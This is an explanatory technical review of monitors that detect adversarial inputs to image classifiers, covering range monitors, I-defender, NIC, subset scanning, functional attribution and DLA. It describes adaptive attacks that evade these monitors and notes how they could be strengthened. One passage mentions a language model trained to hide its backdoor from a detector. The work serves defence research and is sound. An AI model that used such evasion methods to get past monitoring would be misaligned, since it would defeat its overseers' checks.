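When a new picture arrives, the monitor takes the class that the network predicts and looks up the ranges for that class. It counts the neurons whose activations are outside their ranges and calls this number η. It then converts η into a confidence value c:

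c = exp(−η · ln 2 / τ)

Here τ is a tolerance that the developer sets separately for each class. The formula equals c = 2^(−η/τ), so the confidence halves with every additional τ neurons out of range. The monitor rejects the picture if the confidence is below 0.5, which happens exactly when η is greater than τ.

In an example from Rossolini and colleagues, the monitor covers only the first block of an MNIST network, and τ is 10. A normal picture of an eight puts two neurons out of range, so its confidence is 2^(−0.2), or 0.87. An altered picture that the network classifies as a six puts 63 neurons out of range for that class, so its confidence is 2^(−6.3), or about 0.013. The network assigned the wrong answer a probability of 91.8%, so a check for low softmax probability would probably have missed the attack.

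The formula is meant to give users a confidence value on the same scale as the softmax probabilities, but a value of 0.87 doesn't mean that the network is right 87% of the time. The formula doesn't affect the decision to accept or reject, because comparing η with τ gives the same result.

The tolerance is necessary because the monitor checks so many neurons. The network's layer sizes imply that the three monitored layers have 15,220 neurons in total. The trusted set has about 5,900 pictures per digit, so a new ordinary picture of the same digit has roughly a 1 in 5,900 chance of setting a new maximum for any given neuron. Across all the neurons, that is two or three new maximums per picture on average. They also tend to occur together, since an unusually thick pen stroke affects many neighbouring neurons at once. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever a single neuron was out of range would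 flag a large share of ordinary pictures.

### Penalising rare values inside the range

An activation can be within a neuron's training range and still be unusual. Suppose a neuron's activations for trucks are nearly all below 1 or above 4. Single-range coverage would treat an activation of 2.5 as normal.

Multi-range coverage divides each range into equal sections, 16 or 32 in the experiments, and records what share of the trusted pictures fell into each. A neuron then adds the following cost to η:

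- 1 if its activation is outside the whole range;
- 1 − λ if its activation is inside, where λ is the share of trusted pictures in the same section.

If 60% of trusted pictures produced activations in a section, an activation there gets a penalty of 0.4. If only 2% did, the penalty is 0.98, almost as much as for an activation out of range. The monitor adds up the penalties for all neurons and uses the same confidence formula as before.

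On MNIST, this made detection worse for nearly every type of attack, probably because ordinary activations now receive a penalty too. If a neuron's activations are spread evenly over 16 sections, every normal value receives a penalty of 0.94, compared with 1 for a value outside the range. Over thousands of neurons, the normal variation in η can hide the effect of the few dozen that are out of range.

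Rossolini and colleagues also tested a nearest-neighbour method, which stores the activations of every trusted picture. For each monitored layer, it finds the 75 trusted pictures whose activations are closest to those of the new picture and counts how many belong to the predicted class. A fourth method, which recorded the neurons that usually rank highest, performed too poorly to include in the main comparison.

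### Results by type of attack

The table below gives the share of unsafe inputs that the monitors flagged and, in the last row, the share of safe inputs that they accepted. Each limit is the largest change allowed to any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The patches are small squares, placed in the top left corner of the picture, that contain an adversarial pattern. The out-of-distribution inputs are pictures that Rossolini and colleagues altered so heavily that many lost their meaning, although the network still classified them with a probability of at least 99%.

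| Input | MNIST: limit | MNIST: single-range | Fashion-MNIST: limit | Fashion-MNIST: single-range | Fashion-MNIST: nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, smaller change | 0.1 | 99.8% | 0.05 | 85.5% | 91.5% |
| FGSM, larger change | 0.2 | 100% | 0.1 | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| PGD, smaller change | 0.1 | 98.9% | 0.03 | 85.2% | 93.5% |
| PGD, larger change | 0.18 | 100% | 0.1 | 97.9% | 85.9% |
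| BIM, smaller change | 0.05 | 96.8% | 0.015 | 84.2% | 91.6% |
| BIM, larger change | 0.18 | 99.5% | 0.1 | 98.6% | 83.1% |
| CW | none | 97.1% | none | 81.3% | 90.7% |
| Patch | none | 100% | none | 100% | 95.1% |
| Out-of-distribution | none | 100% | none | 100% | 84.2% |
| Safe inputs accepted | | 99.1% | | 89.0% | 92.1% |

Single-range coverage works very well on MNIST, where it misses at most 3.2% of any type of attack and wrongly rejects 0.9% of safe pictures. On Fashion-MNIST, it wrongly rejects 11% of safe pictures and misses 14% to 19% of the attacks that make small changes, which are the closest to the usual limit of 8/255 (about 0.03). The nearest-neighbour method catches more of these small attacks with fewer false alarms, but it is weaker against large changes.

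Rossolini and colleagues ran two existing detectors for comparison, VisionGuard and feature squeezing. Both alter the input slightly, for example by compressing the image, and check whether the network's probabilities change much. On Fashion-MNIST they caught over 99% of CW attacks, but at most 24% of BIM attacks with the larger limit, and they missed all the out-of-distribution inputs. Range monitors have nearly the opposite weaknesses, because large changes push more neurons out of range but also produce wrong answers that slight compression doesn't change.

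The published false-positive rates may be too low. The safe pictures came from a set of 9,000 test pictures that the network had classified correctly with a probability above 0.9. The other 1,000 test pictures include those that it misclassified or classified with a lower probability, and a larger share of these would probably fall outside the ranges. Even at the published rates, if one input in 10,000 were an attack, the monitor would raise about 90 false alarms per attack on MNIST and at least 1,100 on Fashion-MNIST.

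### Adversarial inputs in the calibration

Recording the ranges requires no adversarial inputs, but Rossolini and colleagues used some to set the tolerances. For each class, they chose the τ that best balanced false alarms against missed attacks, using 4,500 safe pictures plus 4,600 adversarial ones for MNIST and 3,800 for Fashion-MNIST. The adversarial pictures were different from those used for testing but came from the same seven attack settings.

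This gives the monitor some information about the attacks in advance. The advantage is probably modest, because calibration sets only ten numbers, one per class, and these can't capture what an attack looks like. Still, the published rates reflect a balance chosen for these attacks. A developer with only clean data would have to fix a false-positive rate and accept the resulting detection rate.

Single-range coverage detected all of the patches and out-of-distribution inputs, even though neither was used for calibration. This is evidence that it can detect kinds of input it wasn't tuned for, at least when they change some pixels a lot.

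### Why the first layer matters so much

Hashemi and colleagues found that late layers worked best for recognising unfamiliar digits, and Henzinger and colleagues also monitored layers near the output. Rossolini and colleagues found the reverse for attacks. On Fashion-MNIST with the stronger version of FGSM, both single-range and multi-range coverage performed very poorly when they removed the monitor from the first of the three layers, even though they recalibrated the tolerances for each combination of layers. The nearest-neighbour method's performance hardly changed.

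Part of the explanation may be that the first monitored layer contains 11,520 of the 15,220 neurons. The pictures probably matter too. Each neuron in that layer takes input from a square of only 5 by 5 pixels. The corners of MNIST pictures are almost always black, so a neuron whose square is in a corner produces the same output for practically every training picture. Its range is therefore nearly a single value, and even a slight lightening of the corner can push its output outside that range.

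The perfect result on patches fits this explanation, because Rossolini and colleagues placed the patches in the top left corner, where the ranges should be narrowest. They chose that corner to keep the patches away from the digit or item of clothing.

If this is right, the monitor mainly detects changes to the background, whether or not they affect the network's answer. Harmless camera noise could then trigger it. The method could also be much less effective on photographs, where the background varies and first-layer neurons have wide ranges.

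We can't check this against Rossolini and colleagues' results, because they tested only small networks on these two simple datasets. They point out that comparable studies used data of similar difficulty, and they leave larger networks and ImageNet to future work. The results on Fashion-MNIST, which is only slightly harder than MNIST, aren't encouraging. The false-positive rate rose from 0.9% to 11%, and detection of the smaller changes fell by more than ten percentage points.

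### Time and memory

Single-range coverage adds little computing time. With all three layers monitored, it added 22.9% to the time the network takes to process a picture. The nearest-neighbour method added 1,188%, so each picture took almost 13 times as long. VisionGuard added 138% and feature squeezing 237%, because both run the network more than once.

The gap between 22.9% and 1,188% partly reflects different set-ups. Rossolini and colleagues ran single-range coverage on an ordinary desktop computer with code written for its graphics card. The nearest-neighbour method needed too much memory for that machine, so they ran it on a much more powerful one. They also used a Python version of the method that wasn't integrated into the network in the same way. They found that the nearest-neighbour method worked just as well without the first two monitored layers, and dropping those layers cut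 the extra time to 255%.

The methods differ more fundamentally in memory use. Single-range coverage needs about 1.3 megabytes here, because it stores only two numbers per neuron and class, however many training pictures there are. Multi-range coverage needs about 11 megabytes with 16 sections and 21 with 32. The nearest-neighbour method stores every activation of every trusted picture, which takes about 3.4 gigabytes even for this small network. Of these methods, only single-range coverage is clearly practical for a small device that has to react in real time.

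### An attack that tries to stay in range

Rossolini and colleagues also designed an attack against their own monitor. It tried both to make the network give a wrong answer, as an ordinary attack does, and to keep the neurons within their recorded ranges. They varied how much weight each goal received. With all the weight on the second goal, the attack produced no adversarial inputs. With the weight divided between the two, it still fooled the network and left far fewer signs for the monitor to detect.

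On MNIST, single-range coverage caught 98.4% of the adversarial inputs when the attack ignored the ranges and 74.9% when the attack gave them three quarters of the weight. The share that escaped detection therefore rose from 1.6% to 25.1%. On Fashion-MNIST, detection fell from 96.8% to 87.4%. These drops are much smaller than those in some adaptive tests of other detectors from 2026.

To counter this, they added 800 of the new adversarial inputs to the calibration data and set the tolerances again. Detection of the strongest version recovered to 92.5% on MNIST and 93.1% on Fashion-MNIST. The share of safe pictures wrongly rejected rose only from 0.9% to 1.4% on MNIST and stayed at 11% on Fashion-MNIST.

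The recovery shows that stricter tolerances stop this attack, but not that the monitor can withstand an attacker who knows about them. Rossolini and colleagues calibrated on samples of the attack and then tested on more inputs from the same attack. The attacker had no chance to respond, for instance by accepting a slightly less confident wrong answer to keep more neurons in range. In practice, an attacker can keep adjusting until an attempt succeeds, and the defender may never get 800 examples to calibrate on.

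The attack also seems to have been weaker than it could have been. It was designed to reduce the total distance by which neurons left their ranges, but the monitor counts how many neurons leave their ranges, regardless of distance. A neuron that is barely out of range adds almost nothing to that total but counts fully towards an alarm. The published formulas also appear to use the ranges of the class that the network gave the original picture, whereas the monitor checks the ranges of the wrong class that the network gives the altered one. An attack that matched the monitor's calculation more closely would probably have got more inputs past it. The 74.9% figure is therefore better treated as an upper limit on the monitor's detection rate under a determined attack than as an estimate of that rate.

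The tolerances can't be tightened indefinitely, because ordinary images also push a few neurons out of range. The false-positive rate on Fashion-MNIST is already 11%.

### Is neuron coverage related to adversarial inputs at all?

The term "coverage" comes from software testing, where programmers measure how much of a program's code their tests have run, because untested code may contain undiscovered errors. Code coverage is of little use for neural networks, which run essentially the same code for every input. *DeepXplore* (2017) therefore proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test input activates above a chosen level. The 10,000 MNIST test images covered only 58% to 84% of the neurons in three networks, which suggested that even a large test set can leave much of a network untested.

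Researchers soon added finer measures, and Rossolini and colleagues based three of their four methods on these, all except the nearest-neighbour one. Single-range coverage comes from boundary coverage, which measures the share of neuron boundaries that a set of test inputs crosses. Each neuron has two boundaries, its minimum and maximum activation during training, so if a test set pushes 30 of 100 neurons above their maximum and 10 below their minimum, it covers 40 of 200 boundaries, or 20%. Testers want high coverage because it means that the tests include unusual cases, while a monitor uses an out-of-range neuron as a reason for an alarm.

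Several studies have since questioned whether coverage measures anything useful:

- Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, compared 100 networks and found that raising coverage didn't make a network more robust.
- *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that adversarial inputs exist throughout the space that the measures divide up. Tests that reach high coverage would then find errors because they search for adversarial inputs, and the coverage itself would contribute little.
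- Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, changed two standard attacks so that they also raised coverage, and produced 2,095 test sets. Only 2 of 64 comparisons showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and the attacks' success, and 33 showed a negative one.
- Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, found that networks didn't steadily become more robust as the coverage of their training data rose. They also found that effective adversarial inputs may not raise coverage.
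- *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) looked at the share of adversarial inputs in a test set and found no moderate or strong positive correlation with coverage. For one of the newest measures, the correlation was −0.54.

*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) replicated the experiments by Yan and colleagues and supported their doubts. Harel-Canada and colleagues did not call neuron coverage useless, and warned only against making it the goal when generating tests. Newer measures are also disputed. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026), Kim, Humbatova and colleagues object that a leading measure from 2023 breaks basic rules of coverage; for example, its value can depend on the order of the tests.

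Rossolini and colleagues reply that these findings don't apply to their method, because it uses ranges to judge single inputs while the network runs, not to judge a set of tests. They are mostly right, because coverage counts a neuron once however many inputs activate it, so a test set's coverage can stay the same while its share of adversarial inputs rises. Also, whether a network becomes more robust after retraining doesn't directly show whether a monitor can recognise an attack.

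The finding that most threatens a range monitor is that effective attacks may not raise coverage, because the monitor can't detect an attack that leaves neurons within their training ranges. But boundary coverage uses one range per neuron for all classes together, while the monitor uses a separate range for each class, so the monitor can detect some attacks that don't raise coverage. Suppose a neuron's activation lies between 0 and 5 for cats and between 0 and 1 for trucks, and an altered cat image that the network classifies as a truck produces an activation of 3. Boundary coverage doesn't rise, because 3 is within the overall range of 0 to 5, but the monitor counts the activation because it is outside the range for trucks.

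To support their reply, Rossolini and colleagues altered the Fashion-MNIST test pictures with FGSM at ten strengths, up to 0.35. As the changes grew, more neurons went out of range on average, and a larger share of the pictures fooled the network. They see this as evidence that their measure is related to adversarial inputs. But larger changes would produce both effects even if the neurons out of range had nothing to do with the wrong answers. To rule this out, they would have had to compare pictures that fooled the network with pictures that didn't, all with changes of the same size, or add random noise of equal strength. Without such a comparison, the high detection rates could come mostly from the size of the changes.

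## Statistical models of normal activations, learned from clean data

An input can produce an abnormal combination of activations even though every neuron stays within its training range. Suppose two neurons each average 2.5 for trucks, with a standard deviation of 1, and usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. Many trucks give activations near 3.5 and 3.5, or near 1.5 and 1.5. Hardly any truck would give 3.5 and 1.5, but a picture that did would pass a check of single-neuron ranges, because each value is only one standard deviation from its mean.

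The Mahalanobis distance d measures how unusual such a combination is. For two neurons,

d² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

where z₁ and z₂ are the neurons' distances from their means in standard deviations, and ρ is their correlation. For activations of 3.5 and 3.5, d² is about 1. For 3.5 and 1.5, it is 20. If the activations follow a two-dimensional bell curve, the second combination is about 13,000 times rarer than the first. Some detectors apply this distance to the activations of each class in several layers, according to the review of earlier work in *GraphRectify* (2026).

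### A probability model for each class

Zheng and Hong (2018), in *Robust Detection of Adversarial Attacks by Modeling the Intrinsic Properties*, extended this idea to classes whose activations form several clusters. After training the classifier, they ran the training data through it again and fitted a Gaussian mixture to the activations of each class:

p(h | c) = w₁N(h; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + w_K N(h; μ_K, Σ_K)

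Here h is the list of activations and c is the class. Each N is a bell curve in many dimensions, with its own centre μ and a matrix Σ that records how much each neuron varies and how pairs vary together. Each weight w is the share of the class that its bell curve covers. The detector, I-defender, rejects an input if p is below the threshold for the class that the network predicts.

I-defender models activations only from fully connected layers, in which every neuron receives input from the whole previous layer. Activations in convolutional layers depend on where an object appears in the picture, which makes their distribution much harder to model.

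On CIFAR-10, I-defender scored between 74% and 91% in six attack settings. A detector trained on one of those attacks scored 98% on that attack but 49% on DeepFool, which is no better than guessing. These scores are probably accuracies on an equal mix of clean and adversarial images, although Zheng and Hong label them as AUCs. I-defender's scores differ between two thresholds, and an AUC covers all thresholds.

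Zheng and Hong set one threshold to accept 95% of the training pictures and a looser one to accept 99%. Moving from the first to the second raised the score on FGSM from 87.5% to 90.5%. If that score is accuracy on an equal mix of clean and adversarial pictures, the gain must come from fewer false alarms, because a looser threshold can't catch more attacks. A three-point gain would require the false-positive rate to fall by at least six points, so the first threshold would have flagged at least 6% of new clean pictures, more than the intended 5%.

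It isn't clear that modelling neurons jointly helped in practice, as a comparison on Fashion-MNIST shows no large advantage. Against FGSM attacks with changes of up to 0.1, I-defender had an AUC of 93%. The single-range monitor of Rossolini and colleagues caught 92.9% of FGSM attacks of that size with 11% false positives, which corresponds to an AUC of at least about 91%. The comparison is rough, because the networks differed, Zheng and Hong prepared their attacks on a substitute network, and Rossolini and colleagues used adversarial images to set their tolerances.

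Zheng and Hong also tested an attacker who knows how I-defender works but not the weights of the network it protects. The attacker trains copies of the classifier and detector, then designs inputs that fool both copies. In one CIFAR-10 test with changes of up to 0.013, or about 3/255, I-defender had an AUC of 84% on the real network but 59% on the attacker's copy. So the defence depends heavily on keeping the weights secret.

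In the same kind of test on ImageNet, I-defender reached an AUC of 97%, but the attack had hardly worked. The network correctly classified 71.0% of the clean pictures and 62.6% of the altered ones, so I-defender was mostly detecting alterations that had not changed the network's answer.

### Two ways to reach a wrong answer

I-defender models activations but not how one layer's activations lead to the next layer's. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2019) argue in *NIC* that attacks work through two channels and that a detector has to monitor both.

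Ma and colleagues explain this with a small network. A picture of class A activates neurons 1, 2 and 3 in one layer and neurons 6 and 7 in the next. A picture of class B activates neurons 2, 3 and 4, then 7 and 8. Suppose an attacker alters a picture of class A so that the network classifies it as B. The altered picture still activates neurons 1, 2 and 3 in the first layer, but it activates 7 and 8 in the second. Ordinary pictures produce each of these patterns, but never both together. They call this the provenance channel, because the attack changes which active neurons in one layer lead to which active neurons in the next.

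An attack can also leave the on-off patterns unchanged. Suppose neurons 2, 3 and 4 activate, followed by 7 and 8, exactly as for a real picture of class B, but the activation values of 7 and 8 are so unusual that class A gets the higher logit. Ma and colleagues call this the activation value channel. An on-off monitor would be of little use against such an attack.

Neural-network invariant checking (NIC) takes its idea from software security. An attacker can make a program jump to an instruction that should never follow the current one, or corrupt the data while the program runs its usual instructions. Programmers guard against both by adding checks for invariants, which are conditions that should always hold. NIC checks for invariants in a neural network, although these are only statistical.

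### Models of single layers

To build NIC's value models, the developer runs clean training pictures through the network and records the activations in each layer. The developer then trains a one-class support vector machine for each layer, an algorithm that learns a boundary around examples of a single kind. Ma and colleagues changed the algorithm to output the probability that an input belongs inside the boundary, instead of a yes or no.

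The shape of the boundary strongly affects how many attacks are caught. On an MNIST network, a version with straight boundaries caught 22% of FGSM attacks, while one with flexible curved boundaries caught all of them. A simpler method based on the five nearest neighbours caught 14%. Ma and colleagues chose curved boundaries because the activations of real pictures form small clusters in a mostly empty space.

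As described, each layer has one value model shared by all classes. The model can therefore score a picture with typical cat activations as normal even if the network classifies the picture as a truck. The range monitors would instead compare those activations with the ranges for trucks.

### Models of adjacent layers

Ideally, NIC would learn which combinations of activations occur in each pair of adjacent layers. But one network in the tests had a layer with 802,816 neurons, and the training data would cover only a tiny part of a space with so many dimensions. Ma and colleagues therefore reduce each layer to a short list of class probabilities:

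1. Cut the network off after a given layer and keep all weights up to that point fixed.
2. Add a new softmax layer and train only this layer to predict the picture's class. The result is a "derived model", which shows what class the features at this depth suggest.
3. Run the clean pictures through the derived models of two adjacent layers and join their outputs. With ten classes, this gives 20 numbers per picture.
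4. Train a one-class support vector machine on these lists.

Suppose a network distinguishes birds, bats and dogs. An early layer might respond to wings, teeth and fur, and the next to "two wings" or "four legs". For some real birds, the early layer's derived model might predict "bat" and the next layer's "bird", because bats and birds both have wings. The pair model would learn to accept this sequence. "Dog" followed by "bird" would be very rare in clean data, so the pair model would treat it as abnormal.

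Ma and colleagues show such a jump in a face recognition network that someone had tampered with. The network identified the person in any picture with a certain patch as the actor A.J. Buckley. For a patched photograph of Mark Pellegrino, the derived model for layer 17 gave Pellegrino a probability of 87%, but the one for layer 18 gave Buckley 93%. For clean photographs of Pellegrino, both models typically give him around 90%.

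This method discards most of the detail in a layer, which Ma and colleagues accept to keep the models small enough to train. Each pair model also covers only one step between layers, so an attack that moved the activations from "dog" to "bird" gradually over many layers might never produce an implausible step.

### Combining the verdicts

For each new picture, every value model and pair model gives the probability that the picture is normal. A final one-class support vector machine, also trained on clean data, uses all these probabilities to determine whether to raise an alarm, so several mildly suspicious results can together raise one.

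Ma and colleagues tested NIC on 13 networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and face recognition, against 11 kinds of attack. The table below shows how much each kind of model contributed on one CIFAR-10 network and one ImageNet network. The attacks in the last two CW rows targeted the next class in order after the true one.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: value models | CIFAR-10: pair models | CIFAR-10: NIC | ImageNet: value models | ImageNet: pair models | ImageNet: NIC |
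|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100% | 52% | 100% | 99% | 30% | 100% |
| BIM | 100% | 64% | 100% | 100% | 25% | 100% |
| DeepFool | 78% | 69% | 91% | 53% | 81% | 90% |
| CW, smallest L2 distance | 82% | 89% | 96% | 90% | 84% | 96% |
| CW, fewest pixels changed | 63% | 98% | 98% | 29% | 100% | 100% |
| False positives | 1.2% | 2.6% | 3.8% | 1.4% | 5.8% | 7.2% |

The results fit the two-channel theory quite well. FGSM and BIM change many pixels slightly, which shifts the values of many neurons in the first layers, so the value models detect nearly all of these attacks. The version of CW that changes as few pixels as possible affects only a few neurons in the first layers, so each layer as a whole looks fairly normal. But the changes switch on different neurons in later layers, which the pair models detect.

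In every comparison that Ma and colleagues report, NIC's false-positive rate is exactly the sum of the rates for the two kinds of model. Apparently NIC raises an alarm if either kind would, and the two almost never flag the same clean picture. Using both kinds therefore catches more attacks, but it also adds their false alarms together.

On MNIST, NIC caught all attacks in every test, with false-positive rates between 2.5% and 3.8%. On the two CIFAR-10 networks, it caught at least 91% of the inputs from each attack and raised false alarms for about 4% of clean images. Across the ImageNet networks, the false-positive rate ranged from 7.2% to 15.9%. If one input in 10,000 were adversarial, NIC would raise about 380 false alarms per adversarial input at a false-positive rate of 3.8%, and almost 1,600 at 15.9%.

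Ma and colleagues generated only 100 adversarial pictures per attack and network, so the perfect detection rates are somewhat uncertain. A detector that misses 3% of attacks would have about a 5% chance of catching all 100. But NIC was clearly more consistent than the detectors they compared it with. Feature squeezing, for instance, caught at least 98% of the CW attacks that changed few pixels on the ImageNet network, but only 21% of FGSM attacks on CIFAR-10.

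NIC added less than 10% to the running time on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 18% to 28% on ImageNet. It can reuse activations that the network already computes.

### Attacking NIC itself

None of the attacks above took NIC into account. Ma and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows everything about the network and the detector. This attacker tried to fool the network while keeping the activations and the derived models' outputs close to those of the original picture.

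Ma and colleagues strengthened NIC for this test by training several versions, each on activations that they had randomly scaled and rounded. They then took a majority vote of three versions. The attack never worked under the settings that an earlier study had used to balance small changes against success. When they removed the restriction imposed by those settings, it succeeded 97% of the time on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

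They emphasise that successful attacks took much longer against NIC. Producing an adversarial picture took about one second without a detector, seven minutes with one version of NIC and 20 minutes with three. Many of the pictures were also unrecognisable to people. However, the average L2 distance on CIFAR-10 was 2.76, which is below the limit of 3.0 that Vashagh and Razavi-Far used in 2026. And 20 minutes on a desktop computer is little protection if a single success is worth a lot to the attacker.

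A better attack might also need less time and smaller changes. This one tried to keep the activations close to those of the original picture, but NIC accepts any activations that resemble those of clean pictures in general.

### Too many small p-values

Subset scanning searches for a group of neurons whose activations are unusually high together, even if none is remarkable alone. It does not need a model of the distribution's shape. Speakman and colleagues introduced it to neural networks in 2018, after it had been used to find unusual patterns in other kinds of data.

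The first step turns each activation into an empirical p-value, which *Identifying Audio Adversarial Examples via Anomalous Pattern Detection* (2020) defines as the share of clean inputs that produced a higher activation in the same neuron. Suppose the developer has recorded a neuron's activations for 1,000 clean pictures, and a new picture gives 3.2. If 40 of the clean pictures gave more than 3.2, the p-value is 40/1,000, or 0.04, so the activation is high but well within the neuron's range.

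For clean pictures, p-values should be spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, so about 5% of them, or about ten in a layer of 200 neurons, fall below 0.05. If the new picture produces 30 such p-values, something is probably wrong, even though a range monitor might not flag any neuron as out of range.

The second step searches for the group of neurons with the highest anomaly score. A common score, the Berk-Jones statistic, compares the share of p-values below a limit α with the share that chance would produce. For a group in which all N p-values are below α, it comes to

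N × ln(1/α)

With α at 0.05, the 30 neurons score 30 × 3.0, or about 90. The ten neurons expected for a clean picture would score about 30. The scan tries many values of α and keeps the highest score. For any α, the best group contains all neurons with p-values below α, so the scan can sort the p-values instead of testing all of the roughly 10⁶⁰ possible groups of 200 neurons.

Even clean pictures get a positive score, because the scan always picks out their most extreme neurons. Neurons' activations also tend to rise together, so a clean picture will sometimes have far more than ten small p-values. The developer therefore has to set the threshold using the scores of other clean pictures.

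Subset scanning and I-defender detect different kinds of joint abnormality. Subset scanning combines many small deviations in the same direction, but it doesn't learn which neurons normally vary together. In the example with activations of 3.5 and 1.5, it would find nothing suspicious, only one fairly high value and one low value. With p-values defined as above, it also misses unusually low activations unless the developer runs a second scan for them.

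The scan reveals which neurons caused the alarm, which *Detecting Adversarial Attacks via Subset Scanning of Autoencoder Activations and Reconstruction Error* describes as a starting point for explaining detections. The method can also scan several pictures at once. *Deep Mining* (Speakman et al., 2020) searched for groups of CIFAR-10 pictures that had unusually high activations in the same neurons. Detection improved as the share of pictures altered with BIM rose. Scanning groups helps when an attacker sends many altered pictures, but not when they send only one.

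The size of the clean sample limits how rare an event an empirical p-value can measure. With 1,000 clean pictures, the smallest value above zero is 0.001. *AdvScan* (2026), which describes a detector for small devices, uses a threshold of 0.00001 with only 100 clean measurements. It can do so because its t-test assumes a bell curve and extrapolates far beyond the data. That threshold would suit settings where attacks are rare, but 100 measurements are too few to confirm that the false-positive rate is that low.

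AdvScan measures the device's power consumption instead of reading activations, but its results are still evidence about which layers to watch. In both networks tested, the last layer reacted most strongly to adversarial inputs. Rossolini and colleagues found the first layer essential for their range monitor, so the best layer seems to depend on the detector and the data.

### Losses that rise and fall together

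All the methods so far, apart from AdvScan, assume that an attack leaves traces in the activations. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, April 2026) avoids this assumption because an attacker can learn to imitate normal activations. Its method tests whether trusted examples can account for the network's answer. These examples needn't come from the training data, but the developer must be confident that the network processes them normally.

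The detector makes many small random changes to the network's weights, keeping them close to their trained values. After each change, it measures the loss for every trusted picture and every new one. The loss is lower when the network gives a higher probability to the class assigned to the picture. Since the true class of a new picture is unknown, the detector assigns it the class that the unchanged network predicted.

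If the network relies on the same internal features to classify two pictures, changes to the network should affect their losses similarly. Suppose the network recognises aeroplanes partly by their wings. A change that weakens its response to wings will raise the loss for most aeroplanes. If an attacker has altered a picture of a frog so that the network classifies it as an aeroplane, that change may hardly affect the frog's loss, and other changes that don't affect real aeroplanes may raise it. Over hundreds of changes, the frog's losses will then correlate only weakly with those of the trusted aeroplane pictures.

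Keenan and colleagues designed the method mainly for backdoors, hidden triggers that someone has built into a network. They also tested it on adversarial inputs to ResNet-18, a common image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | AUC |
|---|---|
| PGD | 98.2% |
| AutoAttack | 97.2% |
| Square, an attack that uses no gradients | 88.8% |
| FGSM | 88.0% |

These attacks did not take the detector into account. Keenan and colleagues also tested functional attribution on a language model they had trained to hide its backdoor from a detector based on Mahalanobis distance. That detector's AUC fell to 66%, while functional attribution's was 100%. Because the model was trained to evade the Mahalanobis detector, the result doesn't show how well functional attribution would detect an attack designed to evade it.

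The AUCs in the table also come from a version that needs all the test pictures at once. It compares the new pictures with one another as well as with the trusted ones, maps them by how well their losses correlate, and measures how far each new picture lies from its nearest trusted neighbours. Keenan and colleagues suspect this works better partly because anomalous inputs resemble one another and form clusters. A system that has to judge each picture as it arrives would lose this advantage, and they report no AUCs for adversarial pictures in that setting.

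FGSM, the simplest attack, was the hardest to detect, which is odd because NIC caught all FGSM attacks on CIFAR-10. One possible reason is that FGSM fools the network less often. If the test included altered pictures that the network still classified correctly, the network may have processed many of them normally, and accepting them would have been correct.

The method is also slow. With 2,000 changes to the weights, it took about 0.12 seconds per picture on an H100, a powerful data-centre chip, and 12 seconds per input for a language model with two billion parameters. About 250 changes gave nearly the same accuracy in a backdoor test and would cut the time per picture to roughly 0.015 seconds. Keenan and colleagues suggest running an activation monitor that takes little compute on every input, and using functional attribution only on the ones it flags. This would reduce false alarms, but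 an attack that got past the activation monitor would not be checked again.

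## A second network trained to recognise attacks from activations

I-defender, NIC and subset scanning learn from clean data alone. A developer can also attack the network in advance, record the resulting activations, and train a second network to distinguish them from normal ones. Sperl, Kao and colleagues (2019) built such a detector in *DLA*, short for Dense-Layer Analysis, where "dense" means fully connected.

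The idea behind DLA comes from research on neuron coverage. But DLA uses the raw activation values rather than counting covered neurons, so the doubts about coverage as a measure hardly affect it.

### Training the alarm network

Sperl and colleagues call the second network the alarm model. Setting it up takes three steps, and the protected network stays unchanged throughout:

1. Alter the training pictures with a standard attack, spread the wrong answers evenly over the other classes, and keep only pictures that fool the network.
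2. Run the clean and the altered pictures through the network. For each picture, join the activations of all dense layers into one list.
3. Label each list "clean" or "adversarial" and train the alarm model to predict the label.

In use, the alarm model takes the dense-layer activations for every new input and alerts a person if it classifies the input as adversarial. It is a small network, with five hidden layers of 77 to 300 neurons. Sperl and colleagues recommend training one alarm model for each attack method and letting the user decide how many must classify an input as adversarial to trigger an alert.

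The tests of DLA used two MNIST networks and two CIFAR-10 networks. Each attack produced about as many adversarial pictures as there were clean ones. The adversarial pictures for the final test were made from test pictures that neither the attacked network nor the detector had trained on.

### Results on known attacks

Sperl and colleagues measure success by the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged inputs that are adversarial) with recall (another name for the true-positive rate):

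F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

When the alarm model had trained on the same attack, F1 was at least 0.97 on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, it was between 0.82 and 0.86 for FGSM, BIM, PGD and DeepFool, and 0.73 for CW. The CW score is only 0.06 higher than a detector would get by flagging every image. With equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, such a detector has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, which gives an F1 of 0.67.

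The false-positive rates are less certain. In 2019, Sperl and colleagues reported average false-positive rates of 2% on MNIST and 22% on CIFAR-10, with 1% and 16% of attacks missed. *Defending Neural Networks with Activation Analysis* (Sperl, 2023) reports false-positive rates of 1% and 14%, with 2% and 21% of attacks missed. The F1 scores are the same in both, but precision and recall are swapped. The accuracies published in 2019 fit the rates published that year, so 22% is probably right for CIFAR-10. At that rate, if one input in 10,000 were an attack, the CIFAR-10 detector would raise about 2,600 false alarms for each attack it caught.

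Sperl later retrained DLA for longer, on newly trained networks, and detection improved greatly, with AUCs of 97% to 100% on CIFAR-10, including 97% and 98% on CW. The first alarm model had apparently not learned all it could from the activations, and Sperl acknowledges that it sometimes underfitted. I-defender scored 74% to 91% on CIFAR-10, though the networks and attacks differed.

### Attacks left out of training

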